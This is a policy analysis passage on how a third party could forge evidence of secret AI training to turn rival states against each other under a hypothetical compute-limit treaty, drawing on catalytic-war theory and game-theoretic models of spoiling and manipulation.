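# False-flag accusations of secret AI training: how a third party could set rival states against each other

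## Background: AI agreements, secret training and three kinds of false accusation

In a false-flag accusation of secret AI training, a third party forges evidence to convince one state that another is training AI models in breach of an agreement between them. The term "false flag" comes from naval warfare, where captains flew another country's flag to deceive an enemy, and now covers any act or evidence that its author passes off as someone else's. The forger hopes that the deceived state will punish its rival, abandon the agreement or attack. Nuclear strategists call the extreme case catalytic war, a war between two powers that a third party deliberately sets off.

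The danger lies mostly in the future, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have announced no agreement that limits how large a model either may train. So neither can yet accuse the other of breaking one. Researchers have drafted such agreements, however, and under any of them each side would have to act on evidence about activity it could not observe directly.

### What training is, and why states would count it

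The AI models behind today's chatbots consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights. When a user types a question, a computer calculates the answer by combining the text with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. Developers start with random weights, let the model predict the next piece of a text, measure the error, and shift every weight slightly to reduce it. Training repeats this process over trillions of words.

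Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second.) As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

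Models generally become more capable as this total grows, so drafters of agreements use it to set limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requiring official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaving smaller runs uncontrolled. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. They argue that counting FLOP is practical because training at the frontier takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can find.

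The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is low by present standards. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. So an accusation that a major AI power had exceeded the limit would describe something its companies already know how to do.

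The Nvidia H100, the chip that the MIRI draft uses as its unit, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at half that speed on average, a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 230 of them for a hundred days, and a run of 10^26 needs about 23,000. At the 2025 price MIRI gives, around $500,000 for sixteen chips, the smaller run would need about $7 million of chips and the larger one about $700 million. An accusation of a hundredfold breach therefore implies that a large and costly building exists somewhere, and the state that receives the accusation can look for it.

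FLOP is only a rough measure of danger. Better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same amount of computation every year, and Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, as they concede, nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous abilities. A government that learned of a run at ten times the limit would know that its rival had broken the agreement, but could not tell from that number alone how much danger the run posed.

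### Why a rival's secret run is frightening

The simplest worry is falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A state that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats could lose its lead in about that time, and might not find out until the rival used the finished model. Several of the works they cite also warn that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt one side to strike first.

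MIRI, by contrast, believes that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe for everyone, including themselves. Many researchers reject that forecast or think it far too confident. But a government that accepted it would see a secret training run abroad much as it would a threat to its own territory, and MIRI's *Summary* acknowledges that such states may take military action in advance.

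Secrecy makes each of these worries worse. The chips that train a new model can also run an existing one for paying customers, so monitors under the draft would first have to work out which of the two a busy data centre was doing. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others have no hidden projects, and they describe the setting as one of low trust, which is a fair description of the present. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said this in the interview where he announced an understanding with Beijing on military AI.

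### What agreements exist in December 2026

The most prominent American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

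In early December the companies agreed to deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the listed commitments concerns the size of a training run. China is not a party to the accord, so Beijing could not invoke it against an American company even if it had evidence of a breach.

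The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI but put very little in writing. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September 2026 talks, describes that affirmation as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

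The two sides resumed talks on AI in September 2026, this time within their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a list of outcomes. Its two AI items were a dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents, which some have compared to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two points from the Chinese side. Berkowitz wrote that it was unclear what kind of incident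 would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A suspicion of secret training might qualify, but neither government has announced that it would.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to work out joint safety measures, or guardrails, for AI, according to *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (РИА Новости). Bessent gave a more definite account of a narrower point, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for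 safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as taking different positions on AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Nothing in this record binds the two powers to a limit on AI training. Domestic law could not serve as a substitute, because a company answers to its own country's regulator and a rival state has no standing to charge it with a breach. Evidence on how governments handle forged accusations therefore has to come from older disputes over weapons programmes and the causes of wars. Because no binding limit exists, the rules that would govern a false accusation are also still open to change.

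### Three kinds of false accusation

If a binding limit existed and one party accused another of breaking it, the accusation could be false for reasons that call for quite different responses.

The most ordinary kind of false accusation is an honest error. Analysts mistake a data centre that serves customers for one that trains a new model, or they overestimate the size of a permitted run. Overestimating would be easy. Even for well-known models, Scher and colleagues found confident estimates of training computation in only some cases, because developers publish so little. The accuser believes what it alleges, and nobody is working to keep it mistaken, so better data or an inspection should clear the matter up if both sides stay calm long enough.

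A party to the agreement may also make a false accusation in bad faith, knowing that the other side has complied or not caring whether it has. It may want inspectors inside a competitor's laboratories, an excuse for its own breach, or a way to leave the agreement while blaming someone else. Because the accusation did not come from a mistake, refuting the evidence will not change the accuser's mind, and the purpose of doing so is to persuade everyone else.

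This report is about accusations based on evidence forged by an outsider. The accuser sincerely believes the charge, the accused has not done what the evidence shows, and the forger belongs to neither government. Both governments would benefit from discovering the forgery, but they are badly placed to do so together. The accused would deny the charge whether or not it was guilty, so the accuser learns almost nothing from the denial. Forgery also differs from an honest mistake, such as a misread satellite image, because the forger can follow the investigation and supply more material when doubts arise.

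An outsider need not be foreign. If a faction inside the accuser's intelligence service forges the evidence without the knowledge of the accusing state's leaders, those leaders are as deceived as they would be by another state. If they ordered the forgery or knowingly used it, the accusation is in bad faith, whoever forged the evidence.

A forged document does not prove that the accused is innocent, so the people judging a dossier have to consider separately whether it is genuine and whether the accused broke the limit. Someone impatient with the lack of genuine proof may forge evidence of a breach that really happened. And once governments know that forgeries circulate, a state caught cheating can dismiss authentic evidence as forged.

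### The example: States A, B and C

In a hypothetical case, States A and B are rivals and the two leading AI powers. They have agreed that neither will train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. State C then forges a dossier of evidence that B is training a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, at an undeclared site. The dossier reaches A's government, but no such training run exists.

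What each government knows matters as much as the facts. C knows all the facts. B knows that it has no hidden site, but it may not know what the dossier contains, or even that A has one. A has the dossier, its own satellites and intercepts, and whatever it already believed about B. As far as A can tell, B may be cheating, A's analysts may have misunderstood genuine material, or somebody may have forged the dossier. If A suspects a forgery, it still has to ask who would want A to believe it.

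C may want any of three results, and the MIRI draft contains provisions for each. The mildest is sanctions, in which A restricts trade with B, especially in chips, and treats B as a proven cheat, but the agreement survives. The second is the collapse of the agreement, in which A withdraws, B follows, and both resume training without limits. The gravest is a strike, in which A attacks the supposed training site with cyber weapons or missiles, and B, knowing it did nothing to provoke the attack, must decide how to respond.

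## Catalytic war: the nuclear idea and what carries over to AI

If State A attacked the supposed training site and State B retaliated, State C would have started a war between two stronger powers without attacking either. Strategists have studied this possibility since early in the nuclear age, and many doubted that it could happen. They were considering a third party that used a bomb rather than false evidence, so each of their arguments needs checking before anyone applies it to an AI agreement.

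### The idea and its authors

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy that catalytic war is named after the chemical catalyst, which sets off a reaction between other substances and comes out unchanged. During the Cold War, he writes, people mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

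Herman Kahn, co-founder of the Hudson Institute, an American policy research organisation, brought such questions to a wide public with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which sold 30,000 copies. Two years later, in *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, he sorted wars by how they begin. An accident starts an inadvertent war, a misreading of the other side starts a war of miscalculation, a deliberate first strike starts a calculated war, and a third party starts a catalytic war. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of passages from Kahn's books, records that he gave the First World War as an example of a catalytic war. That stretches the term, because the smaller states that drew the great powers into war in 1914 did so openly, without needing to deceive anyone about who they were.

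Kahn gave the third party two motives, ambition and desperation. An ambitious second-rank power might hope to move up after the top two had destroyed each other. A desperate country might be losing a war and see a larger war as its only rescue. Kahn imagined India losing to China and wanting the United States to strike China. He expected the danger to grow as nuclear weapons spread, and warned that small nuclear states would raise the risk of "arranged accidents", incidents staged to look unintended. In the same year, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), a full article on the subject.

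Albert Wohlstetter (not the compiler of Kahn's writings), a strategist at the American research institute RAND, also studied the spread of nuclear weapons. His *Nuclear sharing* (Wohlstetter, 1961) examined what would happen if more NATO members acquired them. Henry Sokolski explains the argument in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a volume of Wohlstetter's papers edited by Zarate and Sokolski (2009). Each new nuclear state tends to think the trouble will begin with the next one, the "N + 1" country. Wohlstetter thought it began with the new nuclear state itself, whose small force would strain its alliance and drain money from its conventional defences.

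Some people thought a small nuclear force might protect its owner, since an enemy would fear that it could set off a larger war. In a 1968 paper, Wohlstetter doubted that this would work. He argued that small forces had technical defects that limited their usefulness for "triggering one major power against the other". The Soviet Union needed only a small share of its own forces to neutralise the French one.

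By the 1980s, catalytic war was an established topic in the study of how a nuclear war might begin. *Hawks, doves, and owls* (Allison, Carnesale and Nye, 1985), a Harvard volume on avoiding nuclear war, included a chapter on it by Henry Rowen, an economist who had long worked with Wohlstetter. Other chapters covered accidents, surprise attack and the escalation of conventional wars. According to The New York Review of Books, the editors reasoned that nobody can know how a nuclear war might be set off or controlled, so the two alliances had to avoid any war with each other. Following that advice would also make a catalytic war harder to start, because a third party has far less to exploit when the large powers are not already in a crisis.

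The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the word "catalytic" differently. In his classification of regional nuclear strategies, a state with a catalytic posture keeps a small arsenal to push a powerful patron, usually the United States, into helping it during a crisis. Such a state wants its patron to know who is asking for help, and it doesn't need to forge anything or make two other states fight.

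### Why many strategists thought it unlikely

No catalytic nuclear war has happened, but this is weaker evidence that the risk is low than it seems. No small nuclear power is known to have tried to start one, so nobody has seen how the larger powers would respond. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about the proxy wars of the Cold War. It argues that none of these wars led to a war between the superpowers because a risk that stayed high throughout was managed successfully, though sometimes only barely.

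**A state with secure forces can wait.** Kahn argued that if both sides' weapons are vulnerable to a first strike, even a minor accident may set off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Each side fears that the other is about to strike, knows the other has the same fear, and concludes that it should strike first. A country confident that its weapons would survive "can afford to hold back", in Kahn's words, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to hurry.

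Suppose a bomb destroys a city in State A, and A judges the probability that B sent it to be p. Let D be what A loses by waiting for better information if B is guilty, and W what A loses by retaliating at once if B is innocent. Retaliating at once is better only if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means that p must exceed W / (W + D). If B could destroy A's missiles within the hour, D might be ten times W, and A does better to retaliate once p passes one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If A's missiles are safe in submarines, D may be only a hundredth of W, and A should wait unless it is more than 99 per cent sure that B is guilty. This calculation assumes that waiting reveals the truth, which it may not.

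However, having nuclear weapons does not guarantee secure forces. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Albert Wohlstetter argued that two nuclear arsenals do not produce a stalemate by themselves, contrary to common belief, and that the requirements for deterrence are "stringent". Johnson names India, Pakistan and North Korea as states that may have less robust nuclear command systems, and adds that any state becomes easier to provoke if it plans to launch on warning of an attack. The argument from patience therefore applies much better to some pairs of rivals than to others.

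Attitudes to waiting before retaliating have also changed. For *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn drew on lecture audiences' reactions to a story in which a Soviet strike destroys New York City. The overwhelming majority wanted the president to use the hot line, the direct link between Washington and Moscow that opened in 1963. Kahn believed that five years earlier most people, including technical experts, would have chosen massive retaliation without further contact with the Soviets. Presidents may react differently from lecture audiences, but the change suggests that willingness to wait is partly learned.

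**A few bombs would not look like a superpower's attack.** According to Kahn, an attacker's first objective is to limit damage to itself. A Soviet first strike would therefore have had to hit large numbers of American bombers and missiles almost at once. A third party with a handful of bombs could destroy a city but would leave the American arsenal intact, and American leaders would have to ask why Moscow had done something so suicidal.

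This reasoning is most convincing in peacetime. During a crisis, leaders might mistake a single explosion for a warning shot or a local commander's blunder, and a third party could exploit that by staging an accident. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomous weapons and nuclear risk, describes a limited conventional war between two nuclear-armed states. A third party hostile to both hacks an autonomous weapon belonging to one of them and uses it to attack targets that both had so far spared. During such a war, a small attack would look much like the rival's next move.

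**The instigator risks discovery.** Two nuclear powers that learned who had tried to make them destroy each other would have strong reason to take revenge. That prospect should deter a state with something to lose, but it would do much less to restrain the desperate country that Kahn described. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also suggests that the confusion of a crisis could help a third party stay anonymous. But in an imagined case from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government traces a covert attack on its computers to a domestic robotics company. The company was in trouble with the government and attacked partly to make it more willing to fight a foreign adversary. Both situations are invented, so they cannot settle how often investigators would succeed. Discovery also helps the deceived states only if it comes before they retaliate.

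The economist Thomas Schelling made a more general point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A third party can create a reason for war, but a government still has to decide to fight. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that governments usually decide carefully, noting that few wars have started without policymakers' authorisation and that the United States held back in 1962 when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba (CNAS, 2024). The rarity of unauthorised wars offers little reassurance about false-flag accusations, because a deceived government would still be authorising the war. The 1962 case is more relevant, because American leaders showed restraint despite a real provocation.

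### Johnson's case for taking the idea seriously again

Johnson's 2021 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* revived the idea of catalytic war and applied it to AI. He argues that a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to start one, because it can tamper with the information on which nuclear decisions depend. Fake video and sound are becoming cheaper and more convincing. Military commanders also receive more data than they can check, and overloaded people fall back on fast, intuitive judgements. The article opens with a false 2016 news report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had them too.

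Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute sets out three fictional scenarios:

- **A false-flag cyber operation.** A non-state group deceives two nuclear rivals at once, so that each blames the other. One of them, believing that an attack is imminent, strikes first, and its rival sees unprovoked aggression.
- **False reports of missile movements.** During a period of tension, a third party floods social media and open-source platforms with false information about one state's mobile missile launchers. The rival cannot verify it, comes under pressure from its own military, and launches what it believes to be a pre-emptive strike.
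- **A faked video.** A state hires hackers to produce a video in which a second state's commanders plot an attack on a third. The video reaches the third state's AI-assisted intelligence systems, that state strikes, and the second escalates for fear of losing its leadership and its weapons.

He calls an operation of the kind in the cyber scenario a "double-sided catalytic attack". It appeals to the third party because each victim's reaction seems to confirm the other's suspicion. But each government knows that it did not do what its rival accuses it of, and if the two compare accounts, they may work out that somebody else is involved. The operation therefore depends on the two governments not talking, or not believing each other.

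Johnson acknowledges that such plots can fail. In the missile scenario, for instance, defensive AI tools might expose the false information in time, or the accused state might privately reassure its rival. A deeper weakness of the scenarios is that Johnson passes very quickly over the decision Schelling thought mattered most. The state in the missile scenario strikes because it cannot tell whether the reports are true. A government that uncertain would ordinarily check again with its own satellites, and would have reason to strike only if it feared that its weapons would not survive the delay. The conclusion therefore depends largely on Kahn's condition that forces are vulnerable and time is very short. Johnson states this condition, but it holds more for some pairs of nuclear states than for others.

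The faked video raises a similar doubt, because real preparations for a nuclear strike leave other traces and an intelligence service would look for them. Johnson answers that operators tend to trust automated systems too much (automation bias) and may let a forgery through when a machine has already accepted it. That is plausible for an analyst, but harder to believe of a whole government about to start a nuclear war. His real examples are also much milder than his fictional ones. For example, the 2016 exchange ended when the Israeli defence ministry denied the report.

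Even so, Johnson identified a change that matters for AI agreements, which is that provoking a conflict with information takes fewer resources than provoking one with explosives. A forger trying to break a treaty also has to achieve much less than one trying to start a nuclear war.

### From an explosion to a dossier

Nobody disputes that a nuclear explosion happened, but when State C's dossier arrives, State A has to decide whether the alleged AI training took place at all. This makes it easier for A to do nothing. No one has died, the public may not know that the dossier exists, and A's leaders can put it aside for a month without looking weak. But C no longer needs a bomb, a missile or access to anybody's weapons. It only needs to be believed, so Albert Wohlstetter's objection that small forces are too weak to trigger a great power does not apply.

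The argument that a small attack does not look like the real thing also largely fails for AI. It relied on the difference between the attack a weak state could stage and the one a strong state would launch. A government breaking an AI agreement would hide its work and leave only fragments of evidence, which a forger can supply. Gaps that would normally make a dossier less credible can pass for signs of concealment.

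Physical scale restores part of the mismatch, since a training run at a hundred times the limit would need a building that A can search for. If B were accused of doubling the limit, the alleged run would need only about 460 chips for a hundred days, and those could be almost anywhere. A forger therefore has to choose between an alarming accusation that satellites may refute and a modest one that is hard to check but gives A less reason to act.

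The accuser has far more time to act than it did in the nuclear case. A missile launched from another continent arrives in about half an hour, whereas a training run lasts weeks or months. On the hundred-day schedule, a week's delay lets B complete another 7 per cent of the alleged run. D in the earlier calculation is therefore small, and A should demand very strong evidence before it does anything drastic. Kahn's argument from patience also applies to AI, and for most of a training run it is stronger than it was for missiles.

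It weakens if A believes that the run is nearly finished, or that the model will soon be improving itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that it is hard to imagine either of two rival nuclear powers going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by the other. They might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI. The danger of a forged violation thus depends heavily on what the accuser's leaders already believe about AI, and a dossier that one government would treat as a trade dispute could convince another that this was its last chance to act.

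Kempkey and her colleagues list four things that helped keep Cold War proxy conflicts under control: direct communication between the superpowers, hours to decide, looser control over allied fighters than patrons have today, and a shared understanding of the nuclear red lines. Washington and Beijing have now agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, and a training dispute would probably give them more than hours to decide. But they lack a shared red line. Neither has told the other what it would do about a secret training run, so State C could provoke a reaction that B could not have foreseen.

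State C may also be content with less than war, such as sanctions or the end of the agreement. A nuclear catalyst failed unless it caused a war, and the horror of such a war gave both victims a strong reason to hesitate. Imposing sanctions or ending the agreement by mistake would harm A much less than a wrongful nuclear attack, so W in the calculation falls and A needs less certainty. If a wrongly imposed ban on chip sales would harm A about as much as the delay would if B were guilty, A should act once it thinks guilt more likely than not. The restraint that leaders showed in 1962 therefore offers little reassurance about these milder outcomes, because a president who would never bomb a data centre on the strength of a dossier might still stop selling chips.

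The closest nuclear parallel to a secret training run is a hidden stockpile. Kahn thought it would be "child's play" for a nuclear power to conceal hundreds of bombs after a disarmament agreement, and feared that the cheat would have an enormous advantage if the agreement broke down. He also expected that if clandestine intelligence detected a breach, the violator would accuse its accuser of "fabricating the evidence for some nefarious purpose". A state accused on forged evidence would give the same answer, and would be right that the evidence was fabricated.

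Even a violation that is easy to see can stay in dispute for years. John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn: Applying His Nuclear Strategy Precepts Today* (2010) describes a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that breached the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It was the size of several football fields, and American satellites found it easily. Moscow denied the breach until the end of the Cold War, and some American supporters of the treaty argued that the case remained unproven. Wohlstetter, a sharp critic of arms control, blames wishful thinking. More reassuringly, the episode also suggests that a government can live with a serious and well-founded accusation for years without going to war over it. A training run would be much harder to see than the radar, so a dispute over one could last longer.

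Discovery should also worry State C more than it would have worried a nuclear catalyst. A successful nuclear catalyst might destroy the governments that would otherwise hunt for it. If A imposes sanctions or leaves the agreement, both A and B remain intact, with working intelligence services and years in which to investigate. On the other hand, C has killed nobody, and a government that has publicly accused its rival may be reluctant to admit that it was fooled. A double-sided forgery, with one dossier for A and another for B, would be riskier still for C, because each government would know that the charge against it was false. Each might then doubt the dossier it had received, or decide that the other had invented a charge to cover its own cheating.

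## Who would forge such evidence, and when it pays

### The forger's calculation

The prospect of discovery is only one of the things that State C would weigh before it forged a dossier. Let p be the chance that the dossier brings about the result the forger wants, and G the value of that result to the forger. K is the cost of making and delivering the dossier, d is the chance that somebody identifies the forger, and P is the penalty that follows. Forging pays when

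p × G > K + d × P

Suppose that p is 0.1, G is 100, K is 1 and P is 30, in units of the forger's own interests. The left side is then 10. If investigators have a 20 per cent chance of identifying the forger, the right side is 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7, so forging is worthwhile. At 40 per cent, the right side rises to 13 and forging is no longer worthwhile. The two sides are equal at 30 per cent. A plan that fails nine times out of ten can therefore be worth trying, because the gain from success is large and the attempt takes few resources. Doubling K would lower the break-even point only from 30 per cent to about 27.

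The penalty matters much more, and it varies widely between forgers. A prosperous state that lives by trade might put P at 300. With the other numbers unchanged, it would forge evidence only if the chance of being identified were below 3 per cent. A small group with few assets might put P at 10 and go ahead at any chance below 90 per cent. Investigators good enough to deter the state could therefore fail to deter the group.

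G measures only the difference the dossier makes. If A's leaders already intend to leave the agreement, State C gains nothing from a forgery, and if they would stay whatever the dossier said, p is close to zero. A forger has most to gain when the agreement is working but one side might still abandon it. The forger also has to choose which result to aim for. A strike on B might be worth 500 to State C, but if a dossier had a 1-in-200 chance of causing one, the strike would add only 2.5 to the left side, compared with 10 for the collapse of the agreement.

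In practice p and d are linked, since a detailed dossier is more convincing but gives investigators more to check. The formula also assumes that forgers judge their chances well. People who are certain that B is cheating may overrate p, because they expect A's analysts to find the cheating just as obvious. Some people will therefore forge evidence even when their expected loss exceeds their expected gain.

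### Third states, factions and private actors

**A third state** might want to end the agreement because the limits hurt it. To keep every country below 10^24 FLOP, A and B would have to control chip sales to states outside the agreement, and a government with no say in the limit could see this as an attempt to keep it permanently behind. It might also benefit from hostility between A and B, since each would then compete for its support. But plenty of outsiders would want the agreement to last. If the limits bound only A and B, a third state with its own AI companies could use the time to catch up.

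A government at war may care less about AI than about getting help. Kempkey and colleagues note that there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946. Few of those governments would gain anything from forging evidence about AI, but more countries than before could now be in the position Herman Kahn imagined, losing a war and hoping for a larger one.

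A state has an intelligence service, diplomats and perhaps an existing intelligence exchange with A, so its reports may arrive through a channel A already trusts. It also has trade, alliances and territory to lose. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, describe how Germany tried to set Mexico against the United States during the First World War. The German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a secret telegram proposing that Mexico reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, hoping to delay American entry into the war in Europe. The British intercepted the telegram, Zimmermann publicly confirmed that it was genuine, and Mexico stayed out. The United States declared war on Germany about five weeks after newspapers printed it. Germany forged nothing, but the episode shows how badly such a scheme can end for a state once its victims learn who was behind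 it.

**A faction inside A or B** has better access than any foreign service. Officials in A who think the agreement endangers their country know what A's analysts already suspect, and some of them may help decide which reports reach the leadership. A faction in B knows where B's real data centres are and could mix true details with false ones. It might hope to free B from the agreement's limit by getting A to leave first. Members of either faction risk prison, or worse if charged with treason, though they may count on their superiors to keep the affair quiet to avoid embarrassment.

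*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2012), describes several cases of insiders who provoked a foreign rival. It cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, who described how people within the US government had naval patrols sent back into the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 "with the mission of provoking an attack" by North Vietnam. The mission succeeded and prepared the way for heavy American involvement in the war. The North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether US leaders had approved the patrols, and Baliga and Sjöström think this kind of confusion gives a provocateur extra power.

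Their main example is Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the ISI. In December 2001, militants whom they describe as ISI-sponsored attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilised, and President Musharraf moved troops to the Indian border from the Afghan one, where they had been putting pressure on militant groups. The ISI thus damaged relations with a country it regarded as an implacable enemy and eased the pressure on the extremists it supported at home.

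**Private actors** are the most varied group. A company might want the limit lifted so that it can train larger models, or want A to cripple a foreign competitor with sanctions. A contractor that A pays to look for hidden training may need to find some to get its next contract. Either could have access to commercial records or imagery, which makes its reports worth reading. A court can bankrupt a company for forging evidence and imprison its managers, but the shareholders lose no more than they invested.

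Activists and extremists could forge evidence for opposite reasons. A group that opposes every limit on AI would want the agreement to collapse. One that expects AI to kill everybody might want A to uphold the limit by force, and might persuade itself that its forgery stands in for evidence of a real breach that nobody has found. Such groups usually have little access to secret material and little standing with governments, but they do not always need either if the two sides are suspicious enough. Baliga and Sjöström mention the Chicago riots of 1919, which Irish-American "athletic clubs" deliberately provoked. Some African Americans in the city already believed that white men were hiding guns and ammunition in their cellars for the next riot.

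### How extremists break agreements

Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) explains how a weak group can wreck an agreement between stronger parties. The paper is about violent extremists, but a forger would exploit the same uncertainty about whether the other side can be trusted.

Each party to a new peace agreement fears that the other will accept its concessions and then return to fighting from a better position. Neither can observe the other's intentions, so both look for signs, and extremists provide one by attacking. The targeted side must judge whether the moderates it signed with were unable to stop the attack or chose not to. If it concludes that they chose not to, it stops trusting them, and the agreement can fail even if the moderates were sincere.

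Kydd and Walter's surprising result is that extremists do more damage when the targeted side believes that the moderates are strong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the targeted side is 70 per cent confident that the moderates are trustworthy, and expects an attack to get through 80 per cent of the time if they are untrustworthy. If trustworthy moderates are strong and let only 20 per cent of attacks through, a single successful attack cuts that confidence from 70 to about 37 per cent. If trustworthy moderates are weak and let 70 per cent through, confidence falls only to about 67 per cent, because the targeted side already expected most attacks to get through even if the moderates were trustworthy.

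The Israeli-Palestinian peace process fits this pattern fairly well. Hamas attacked around the signing of the Oslo accords in 1993 and the Cairo agreement in 1994, and the talks went on. In 1994 only about a third of Israelis thought Yasser Arafat's Palestinian leadership could control terrorism. Then Arafat won the Palestinian election of January 1996 by a landslide. Hamas bombed Israel again within weeks, Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and in May the Labour government lost to Likud, a party much less willing to compromise. Many other things influenced that election, so this case alone cannot confirm the pattern.

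Kydd and Walter (2006), in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, call this tactic spoiling and say extremists use it when relations between enemies are improving. Iranian radicals seized 52 Americans in Tehran in 1979, three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister was photographed shaking hands with the US national security adviser. The timing of a dossier about secret training is therefore a weak clue to whether it is forged. A forger has more reason to deliver one just before a ratification vote or a renewal than in a quiet year, but real evidence can surface at such moments too, partly because analysts look harder then.

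The theory applies to AI with one complication. After a bombing, everyone agrees that a bomb went off and argues only about what it reveals, whereas the secret training alleged in the dossier may never have happened. Kydd and Walter's question arises mainly if the dossier blames a company or laboratory in B rather than B's government, because A must then decide whether B's leaders allowed the training or failed to notice it. If A thinks that B controls its companies closely, it will tend to assume that B's leaders allowed the training. A forged charge against a company would therefore do more harm to a government known for tight control than to one that nobody expects to know everything its companies do.

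### An outsider who only talks

Baliga and Sjöström asked whether an outsider could cause a conflict with nothing but words. Their model has two leaders, here called the home leader and the rival leader, who simultaneously choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Hawkish might mean arming, moving troops or leaving an agreement. Each leader has a private cost of being hawkish, c, which the other does not know. M is the benefit of being the only hawk, and L is the loss from being the only dove. A leader's payoffs are:

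| | Other leader is hawkish | Other leader is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawkish** | −c | M − c |
| **Dovish** | −L | 0 |

If a leader thinks the other will be hawkish with probability q, the leader gains M − c + (L − M) × q by being hawkish rather than dovish. When L is larger than M, this gain rises with q, so each leader wants to be more aggressive when they expect the other to be. Economists call such actions strategic complements. When L is smaller than M, the gain falls as q rises, so a leader who expects aggression backs down, and the actions are strategic substitutes.

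With complements, a leader whose cost c is below M is always hawkish, and one whose cost is above L is always dovish. Moderates, whose costs fall in between, want to match what they expect the other leader to do. Evdokimov and Garfagnini later ran an experiment with payoffs equivalent to M = 10 and L = 85, and with c equally likely to take any value from 0 to 95. Without an outsider, each leader should be hawkish if c is at most 47.5, which happens half the time, so both should be dovish in a quarter of cases.

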